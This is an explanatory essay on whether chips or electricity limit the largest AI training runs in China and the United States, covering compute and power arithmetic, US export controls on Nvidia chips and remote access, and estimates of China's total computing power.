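# How the Limits on Scaling AI Training Differ Between China and the United States

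## What limits the size of a training run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialized chips process large amounts of text, images or other data in batches, and after each batch they adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, so developers have kept enlarging them. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 study from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that the amount of computation used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year.

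A larger training run requires more chips, electricity to power them, money for both, and time. Most of the companies that compete at the largest scale are American or Chinese, and the two groups are often said to face different shortages. *The Mirror Scarcity*, a University of Washington web essay, says that "America has the chips and the money but not the electrons", while China has the electricity but lacks the chips.

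Two studies offer some support for the claim that chips limit training runs in China while power limits them in the United States. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, argued that China's own factories cannot supply enough AI chips for the largest runs, and that its top developers still rely mainly on chips designed by the American company Nvidia. For the United States, a 2024 Epoch AI study forecast that power would probably be the first constraint to limit the growth of training runs before 2030, followed by chip manufacturing. This is weaker support than it may seem, because the forecast concerned runs about 5,000 times larger than a leading run of 2024, and the study judged runs of that size feasible despite the constraints.

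### Two formulas

The amount of arithmetic in a run depends on four numbers:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures how fast it is done. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, where developers need it to work out whether a model crosses a legal threshold. It tolerates an error of 30%, which suggests how rough these estimates are even for people who own the chips.

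Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for how fast a chip computes when it is never idle. For Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 1e15 (a 1 followed by 15 zeros).

Utilization is the share of that peak that ends up as useful training work. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or other chips, or stand idle during repairs. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. At full speed those chips would have performed about 1e26 FLOP, but the run came to 3.8e25, a utilization of 38%. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples. Chips fall short of the peak even on matrix multiplication alone, the operation they are built for. Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which H100s reached 70 to 75% of it.

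The formula covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. It excludes experiments and failed attempts, which often use many chips too. The Commission similarly leaves out exploratory research and discarded experiments, but it counts the computing a developer uses to generate private training data.

The electricity takes a shorter sum:

Site power = number of chips × watts per chip, including cooling and networking

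An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Servers and networking roughly double that, and cooling and power distribution add about a fifth more. Epoch AI multiplies these factors and rounds to 1,700 watts per chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses a simpler rule, that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which gives 1,400 watts.

### A run of 1e27 FLOP

A training run of 1e27 FLOP would use about fifty times as much computation as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Finishing it in 100 days would take roughly 330,000 H100 chips, because at 35% utilization each chip performs 3.5e14 useful FLOP per second, or about 3e21 over the 8.64 million seconds of the run. The chips would need about 460 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, or about 560 megawatts at 1.7 kilowatts each.

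The chips would cost about $8 billion at $25,000 each, the average price that Epoch AI's *Methodology* derives from public remarks by Nvidia's chief executive. Servers, networking and buildings would add to that cost.

The chip count depends on utilization, which is uncertain, and on peak speed, which is easy to misread by a factor of two. At the Commission's 50% utilization, the same run needs only about 230,000 chips. Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, but says in a footnote that this assumes sparsity, a technique that skips multiplications by zero, and that the speed without it is half as high. Someone who misses the footnote will conclude that 165,000 chips are enough. The H100 does reach 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers without sparsity, so a developer who trains in that less precise format can halve the chip count if utilization doesn't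 fall.

### Only one shortage counts at a time

Halve the number of chips in the example and the run shrinks by half. Halve the power and the same thing happens, because half the chips have to stay off. Losing both halves costs no more than losing one:

| Chips owned | Site power | Chips that can run | Run in 100 days | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330,000 | 460 MW | 330,000 | 1e27 FLOP | chips and power equally |
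| 165,000 | 460 MW | 165,000 | 5e26 FLOP | chips |
| 330,000 | 230 MW | about 165,000 | 5e26 FLOP | power |
| 165,000 | 230 MW | about 165,000 | 5e26 FLOP | chips and power equally |

A developer can run only as many chips as it has and can power. The binding constraint is the one input whose increase would allow a larger run. In the second row of the table, that input is chips, so another power station would add nothing to the run. In the third row it is power, so another shipment of chips would sit unused. The claim about the two countries is that Chinese developers are in the second row and American developers are in the third.

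Money is the limit when a developer could get enough chips and power at the going price but cannot afford them. Time is a more flexible limit. The developer with 165,000 chips can still reach 1e27 FLOP by training for 200 days, but the model's methods will be another three months older when it is finished. Epoch AI thought runs longer than a year unlikely for this reason. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* reports that many runs already exceed 100 days and projects that their length will grow by only 10 to 20% a year. A longer run can therefore make up for a twofold or perhaps threefold shortage, but hardly for a tenfold one.

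### Counting mixed chips

Few developers and hardly any countries own only H100s, so analysts convert all chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI compares 8-bit speeds. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. On this measure, the world's stock had passed 15 million when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The 330,000 chips in the example would be about 2% of that stock.

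The H100-equivalent is a convenient unit, but Epoch AI itself calls it an imperfect proxy. It is based on peak speed, which chips may not reach in practice. The Ascend 910C, the leading chip from the Chinese company Huawei in mid-2025, has 76% of an H100's 16-bit speed on paper, but it delivered about 60% of an H100's performance in tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which Blablová and Rahman cite. A stock of 100,000 such chips is therefore 76,000 H100-equivalents by the paper specifications, or about 60,000 by DeepSeek's tests. Non-Chinese chips can have the same problem. After five months of testing, Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, concluded that the paper specifications of AMD's competing chip did not represent its real performance.

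Total compute also leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor that keeps it supplied with data, while the H100 has 80. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* points out that the two chips have the same processing performance, so total compute is the same whichever one a country receives. Total compute doesn't include the speed of the links between chips either, which matters more as a training run uses more chips.

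The most serious omission for comparing chip and power limits is how much power each chip uses. Nvidia's later B200 does 2.25e15 FLOP per second at 1,000 watts. Using the specifications that Blablová and Rahman list, the same 35% utilization, and a doubling of chip power for overhead, the 1e27 run takes about 147,000 B200s and 290 megawatts. On Ascend 910Cs it takes some 440,000 chips and 620 megawatts, and these figures favor Huawei because its large clusters have had poor utilization. A developer short of power can get more computation from it by buying newer chips. One that has to use older designs needs more chips and more power, so a chip shortage offsets part of any advantage in electricity.

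### Signs of a shortage

No company publishes its binding constraint, so outsiders have to infer it from behaviour.

If chips are scarce, buyers should pay well above the normal price, and some will break the law to get them. Data halls with working power connections should stand empty. Firms should also rent computing power on chips in other countries, which a company with idle chips at home would have little reason to do. Some of this is visible in China. Epoch AI found street prices of $35,000 to $69,000 for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down to satisfy American export rules, compared with its own working range of $25,000 to $35,000. It doubts the top figure, so the premium may be small. The University of Washington essay cites smuggling prosecutions but does not estimate how many chips got through. It describes Chinese campuses that nobody can fill only as something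 that could happen "in principle", and gives no count of empty halls.

Whether a company rations its chips may be a better sign of what limits its training runs, since companies save their best chips for training when they don't have enough of them. Blablová and Rahman report that the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent planned to run finished models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training.

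If power is scarce, developers should have chips in storage, generators beside their data centers, and sites chosen for their grid connections, but each of these signs can be misleading. Chips always take time to put into operation, so a growing industry will always have some in storage. On-site generation is also cheap compared with the hardware it powers. Epoch AI estimated that paying for all the gas plants behind a run would add only about 20% to a developer's hardware bill. A company with idle chips would be willing to pay that, and once the turbines are running, power no longer limits it. Generators are therefore evidence that the grid was slow to supply power, but they don't show whether the run was any smaller.

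China also steers data centers toward cheap electricity, even though it is said to have power to spare. A 2022 government plan sends training work to Inner Mongolia, Gansu and other western regions.

### From a national total to one run

A country's largest training run uses only part of its chips, because no company owns all of them or trains one model with everything it has. Epoch AI estimated that at the start of 2024 Google, which had the most chips, held between 400,000 and 1.4 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 1.5 to 3.5 million, or around a third. Assuming that a company could devote 80% of its chips to training, Epoch AI estimated that the largest single run could use 26% of the world total, with a range of 16 to 40%.

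The 80% figure looks high. It comes from a calculation that assumes training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, and Epoch AI has since reported that AI's power demand splits roughly equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). If the leading company follows that split, its largest run would use a third of a third, or about 11%, of the country's compute. To support the 330,000-chip example, a country would need 1.3 million H100-equivalents using the 80% figure, or 3 million using the equal split.

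The discount matters most where many companies divide a small stock. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman put the theoretical output of China's Ascend chips at 1e28 FLOP a year, which sounds like ten runs of 1e27. Over 100 days and at 35% utilization it comes to just under one, and only if every Ascend chip in the country worked on the same model. In fact dozens of developers share them, and much of the capacity goes to inference. (Chinese developers have Nvidia chips besides; the full count is a separate problem.)

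National electricity totals are a similarly poor guide to how large a training run can be. American power plants generated 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, about a thousand times what the 1e27 run needs. But a developer needs several hundred megawatts at one site, or at a few sites with fast links between them, by the date the chips arrive. Amazon's campus in Pennsylvania is next to a 2.5-gigawatt nuclear plant and had a contract for up to 960 megawatts. In 2024 two utilities were trying to limit it to 300 megawatts, enough for about 210,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each.

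## What Chinese developers may legally buy and rent

A Chinese developer that wants more computing power from American chips can legally buy the chips and install them in China, or rent time on chips in another country, which is called remote access. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, began restricting purchases in October 2022 but left renting mostly alone until November 2026. The Chinese government restricts purchases too, by deciding which foreign chips may enter the mainland. Smugglers also bring in some chips.

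### From the A100 to the H20

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Its 16-bit speed is about half as high, which gives almost the same TPP, so regulators avoid the factor-of-two confusion that comes from comparing peak speeds at different precisions.

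The October 2022 rule required a licence for any chip that scored at least 4,800 on this scale and had links to other chips carrying at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both thresholds, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would deny licences for China by default. BIS later said the rule aimed to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them.

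Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the peak arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. The slower links reduced utilization somewhat in large training runs. Chinese companies could buy the H800 without a licence for roughly seven months in 2023.

| Chip | TPP | Links between chips | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | licence needed since October 2022 |
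| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | licence needed since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | free until late 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | free until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | free until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 GB/s | licence needed, denial presumed |

BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November. It kept the licensing requirement for the whole of China, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) notes. It also added lower limits that combined TPP with chip area, and for a chip as large as Nvidia's these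 began at a TPP of 2,400.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and was poorly suited to training. At 35% utilization, a 100-day run of 1e27 FLOP would take about 2.2 million H20s, compared with 330,000 H100s. But the H20 had faster memory than the H100, which made it useful for running trained models.

In December 2024 BIS issued new controls on the parts and machines that Chinese factories need to make AI chips. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the controls covered high-bandwidth memory for the first time, and their stated purpose was to delay China's development of advanced AI and of its own chip industry. BIS also tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and added 140 organizations to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that companies may not supply without a licence. These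 rules affected what Huawei could produce more than what developers could buy from Nvidia.

Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government told the company it needed one. Three months later the US government said it would grant the licences, and in August President Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. The Chinese authorities also discouraged companies from buying it, which made the Chinese government a larger obstacle to a sale than the American one for the first time.

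### The H200 licences

Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20, since the H200 has the same processing speed as an H100 and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls within those limits, as does AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, do not.

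An exporter's sales to China must not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The buyer must screen its own customers to keep anyone on a prohibited list from using the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the testing must take place in the United States. Because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, they have to pass through American customs for testing, which makes them subject to a 25% tariff that Financial Express (2026), relaying Reuters, lists among the terms. On a chip with a declared value of $25,000, the tariff is $6,250.

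Of the conditions, the volume cap most directly affects the size of training runs. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If American customers have received 800,000 H200s, China may receive up to 400,000. The H200 is already two generations old, and China's allowance will stop growing once American buyers stop ordering the chip.

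Under the rule, BIS reviews a Chinese company's application case by case if the company wants the chips in China, but still presumes denial if it wants them for its own data center in Malaysia.

### Chips waiting in Hong Kong

An American licence allows the chips to be exported, but the Chinese government must also let them in. It withheld permission for months, and the first H200s reached mainland buyers in August 2026, about seven months after the American rule. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American allowance was thought to be as high as 100,000 chips, and that most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

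Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that by November Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland.

The chips may be held in Hong Kong because this suits both governments. American export law counts Hong Kong as part of China, so a licence for China covers it, while Beijing treats it as outside the mainland. A Chinese company would need further American permission to move the chips to a third country, and BIS presumes denial for such transfers.

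The figure of 600,000 is uncertain. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, enough for only 96,000 chips at $25,000 each. Either the rest were sold in other quarters, Nvidia had not yet booked them as sales, or the figure is too high. Under the volume cap, 600,000 licensed H200s for China would also imply at least 1.2 million shipped to American customers, which is another way to check the figure.

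If it is even roughly right, though, part of China's chip shortage is Beijing's own choice. Pooled for 100 days at 35% utilization, 600,000 H200s would perform about 1.8e27 FLOP, nearly twice the example run of 1e27, although nobody would pool them because they belong to several companies, each with its own allowance. A single company with 100,000 H200s could train a model with 3e26 FLOP in 100 days. With the 10,000 that Beijing has let in, it could manage 3e25, somewhat less than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

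Beijing is usually said to limit imports of Nvidia chips because it wants technology companies to buy Chinese processors. Imported H200s take sales from Huawei and its smaller rivals, which need revenue to develop better chips and customers to write software for them. The government is in effect accepting smaller training runs now in the hope of depending less on Nvidia later. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how fast Chinese factories can expand.

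China's chip shortage is only partly voluntary. Washington caps the number of H200s Nvidia can sell to China and has never allowed it to sell Blackwell chips there, although the company asked. Which government is holding up a shipment makes little difference to ByteDance, but it matters for a forecast because Beijing could release the chips in Hong Kong without any change in American law.

Releasing them might not restart shipments. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data center products to China. (Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20.) Nvidia had also left such sales out of its forecast. Kress gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026), and Nvidia hasn't said whether the halt is permanent.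 The American licensing policy was still in place, so the decision was Nvidia's. It limited legal purchases of the company's data center chips to those that had already left the factory.

### Renting abroad before November 2026

Chinese developers used to be able to avoid almost all of these restrictions by renting computing power. The October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention, for example, a data center operator in Malaysia that owned the chips and rented out their computing power. BIS had also advised companies that computing services fell outside its regulations.

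A data center industry grew up around that reading. An analysis in the National Law Review (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, far beyond what their economies would suggest, as data centers there served Chinese customers. Besides being legal, renting let Chinese companies use Blackwell chips that no licence would have let them own.

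The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have imposed licensing requirements on most of the world, with countries sorted into tiers and a small allowance for low-volume orders. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and did not replace it for the next 18 months.

### The remote-access rule

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which applies while the public comments on it. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data center abroad if it knows that the data center gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum over all the chips involved. At 15,832 TPP each, 758 H100s exceed that threshold. The National Law Review analysis gives the equivalent for newer hardware as 334 B200s, or five racks of 72.

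In 100 days at 35% utilization, 758 H100s perform about 2.3e24 FLOP, which is very little for a large training run and around 0.2% of the 1e27 example. The AI Diffusion Rule's low-volume allowance was more than twice the computing power of those 758 chips, at 26.9 million TPP a year for each customer.

The limit applies to the whole data center rather than to each customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS counts the access that all covered companies receive at the site. If ten Chinese startups each rent 100 H100s at one data center, the operator is over the threshold even though no single startup is close to it. Covered companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in any of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, so a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary is covered too.

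An operator also cannot stay under the limit by spreading customers over several buildings, because BIS counts data centers that share workloads and resources over a network as one. This makes the limit hard to avoid for training, since a developer has to connect its chips to train one model on them, so those chips count together.

The seller must collect the data center's records of its customers and their owners. If the data center refuses to provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the Chinese use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) cites the rule's preamble to show that the rule also covers a data center whose non-Chinese customer is training models for a Chinese company.

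None of this amounts to a ban, since BIS reviews applications case by case, and everything depends on how many it approves.

Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that don't "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is a serious threat to an operator that wants to buy the next generation of chips, even if BIS takes no action on the chips it already has.

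The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are, because BIS sees a higher risk there that the chips will end up with prohibited users. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt in the five countries if the supplier files monthly reports. That exemption doesn't cover the data center control, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips without a licence but can't rent 758 H100s to Chinese customers.

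Chinese companies may still rent any amount of computing from data centers for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a feed, if the exporter files a report with BIS. The system must do nothing else, and it can't generate new content. ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips abroad to choose which videos people see, but not to train a language model.

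Chinese developers may also be able to rent chips in the United States. The rule applies to exports, and a chip in an American data center has not left the country. On the National Law Review's reading, the text does not cover a Chinese company that rents there. This could make the United States the safest place for a Chinese developer to rent Nvidia chips, which would be a strange result, and BIS may well close the gap.

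The rule addresses another way to get chips, in which a Chinese company designs its own and has a foreign factory make them. Factories now have fewer ways to show that such chips fall outside the controls. This affects the supply of new chips more than access to existing ones.

### Whether BIS has the power to do this

Lawyers disagree about whether existing law allows BIS to control computing services. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over goods, software and technology that leave the country. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that "providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its authority to cloud computing but that Congress has not passed. That support weakens any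 later claim that BIS already had this authority.

BIS has a reasonable case for regulating how newly exported chips are used. A licence to ship a chip to Malaysia is an ordinary export licence, and regulators have long made such licences depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. BIS's case looks weaker for chips that an operator already owns. It argues that switching them to a prohibited use counts as a "transfer" within the country and needs authorization, even though the chips have not moved and the operator may have had no part in the original export.

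BIS goes further on past conduct. It now maintains that the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered a data center if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of its total computing power. It advises companies that read the rule differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the earlier advice. They could still change behaviour before any court rules on them, because an operator that has rented most of its chips to one Chinese customer since 2024 now has to decide whether to report rentals it believed were legal.

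The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this unusual arrangement as a sign that the government was divided over issuing the rule. BIS will decide the licence applications, but because it did not write the rule, there is some doubt about how strictly BIS will apply it.

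On 17 November, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and promised countermeasures if it persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the threat came days before a summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before existing operators need their licences.

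## How much computing power China has

Nobody publishes a total for China's computing power, so researchers estimate each source of chips and add them up. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, counts legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips rented abroad. It estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

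| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | sellers' financial filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | indictments, press reports, simulation |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | company reports, Epoch AI's Huawei figures |
| Rented chips | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | tender documents, press reports, simulation |

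The overall range of 1.75 to 4.8 million is probably too wide. Its ends match the sums of the four lower ends and the four upper ends, and the true figure would be that low or that high only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, the range narrows to roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

### Legal imports and Chinese-made chips

Legal imports are the most reliable part of the count because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and disclose much of what they sell to China in their filings. The A100 is harder to count than the chips Nvidia later made for China, since Nvidia sold it worldwide and Zakaria had to estimate China's share.

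China bought about 1.5 million H20s, more than three times its A100s, A800s and H800s combined. Each counts as only 0.15 of an H100, so together they come to 224,000 H100-equivalents. About half of the legal total therefore comes from a chip that is poor at training. ChinaTalk's figure of 0.66 of an H100 for AMD's MI308X, which it describes as AMD's counterpart to the H20, looks too high. A chip that fast would have needed an export licence. Correcting the figure would remove perhaps 17,000 H100-equivalents.

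The count leaves out Nvidia's H200. That hardly mattered in July 2026, when a senior US commerce official told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). If Beijing released the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, the stock on the mainland would grow by about a third.

Huawei supplies about 700,000 of the 904,000 Chinese-made H100-equivalents, mostly through 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. Those 910Cs equal 499,000 H100s by their specifications, or 390,000 if each delivers the 60% of an H100's performance that DeepSeek measured. Nine smaller makers, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, supply the other 204,000.

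Nvidia was still China's largest supplier of AI cards in 2025, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Huawei had overtaken it as China's main source of rated computing power. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* relays an estimate by the research firm IDC that suppliers shipped about 4 million AI cards in China in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia and 1.65 million from Chinese makers. IDC's Nvidia figure for that one year is higher than ChinaTalk's count of 1.9 million Nvidia chips entering China legally since 2020, presumably because IDC includes weaker cards that ChinaTalk leaves out, and perhaps some smuggled ones.

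### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range from under 20,000 to nearly 800,000. CNAS multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For example, 75 sellers with 1,900 chips each would account for about 140,000. Reporters can find these sellers because selling the chips is not illegal inside China.

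ChinaTalk counted the 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, which is too many because CNAS assumed that about a third were older A100s. Adjusting for these lowers the CNAS estimate to about 103,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random from a plausible range many thousands of times to produce a distribution of estimates. The median was 312,000. The same simulation had given 240,000 before American prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, so this one case raised the estimate by 30%.

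About three weeks later, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the total smuggled through 2025 higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two estimates, one of the chips that had left legitimate supply chains (a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents) and one of the chips that Chinese sellers had handled (700,000). It found only about a quarter more smuggled chips than ChinaTalk had, but assumed that around half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to more than two H100s.

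Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up about nine-tenths of that. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors explicitly claim only that $510 million of servers reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 or so may or may not be in China. Neither case has been proven in court.

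Undetected smuggling is the larger problem. Epoch AI assumed that authorities and reporters catch between 10% and 80% of smuggling. If cases worth 200,000 H100-equivalents are real, the total would be 250,000 at an 80% detection rate and 2 million at 10%.

Trade statistics can be used to check the smuggling estimates without relying on indictments. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing power, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone. Some of those servers may contain no AI chips, but the gap makes the lower end of the smuggling estimates less likely.

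### Rented chips

The rental figure is the largest of the four and the least reliable. Zakaria simulated it from ranges for known foreign clusters, such as those of ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, and for American, European and other Asian data centers. He then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered deals.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated bounds instead. The upper bound, about 9 million H100-equivalents, is all the computing power available to rent worldwide, excluding that of American frontier labs. The lower bound, 670,000, is an estimate of what Chinese customers actually rent, based on press reports and company statements. King thinks the lower figure is closer to the truth. Using it would reduce ChinaTalk's total from 2.8 to 2.5 million.

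### Two checks on the total

A day after the supply-side count, ChinaTalk published a companion estimate by Nick Corvino, who started from workloads instead of chips and also reached 2.8 million. The two authors compared results only after finishing, so their agreement looks like strong confirmation.

Corvino estimated that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on the chips needed for inference and training. Inference requires the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously, or 431,000 chips, since deployed chips are busy about 55% of the time. For training, Corvino took the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, added 50% for likely underreporting, and extended the result to the other Chinese developers, for a total of 298 million chip-hours a year. A training chip that works four months a year at 80% utilization provides 2,336 hours, so training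 requires about 128,000 chips. Corvino then divided the combined total of about 558,000 by 20%, the estimated share of all purchased chips in use at any moment, to get 2.8 million. A share of 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million.

The last step multiplies the answer by five, which seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already allows for it. The chips in use at a given moment are the 237,000 for inference plus an average of 34,000 for training, and dividing that total by 20% gives less than 1.4 million. Alternatively, the 558,000 may omit only chips that are in transit or awaiting installation. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide were operating at the end of 2025, and dividing the 558,000 by that 80% gives about 700,000. Corvino's workload figures may be too low, particularly for surveillance and military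 use, but the match with the supply-side count is weak evidence for either estimate.

A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is 1e15 FLOP), according to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk. The comment doesn't include the precision. The total equals 1.6 million H100s if it was measured on 16-bit numbers, but only 800,000 if it was measured on 8-bit numbers. The 16-bit reading fits much better with ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million H100-equivalents on the mainland, of which 1.4 million came from legal imports and China's own factories.

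### China's share of the world's stock

Published estimates of China's share of the world's computing power range from about 5% to 14%, mostly because they measure different things. The table uses ChinaTalk's figures and Epoch AI's world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| What the count includes | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought legally | 1.16 million | 6% |
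| plus other Chinese makers | 1.37 million | 7% |
| plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| plus rented chips | 2.84 million | 14% |

Epoch AI's own figure of just over 5% at the end of 2025 corresponds to the first row. Its later figure of about 10%, based on customs records and domestic production since 2022, is closer to the third row. Smuggled servers that Chinese customs recorded as ordinary imports could account for part of the difference.

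Comparisons can also count some chips twice. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. If ChinaTalk's 2.8 million were compared with an American count based on ownership, a million H100-equivalents rented from American companies would therefore appear in both countries' totals. A chip missing from a Malaysian data center could likewise appear in both the smuggling and the rental estimates.

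Retired chips matter less. ChinaTalk counts chips that have failed, and Epoch AI estimates that chips typically last three to six years, so China's earliest A100s may have failed already. But all the A100s together have only as much computing power as 62,000 H100s, about 2% of the total.

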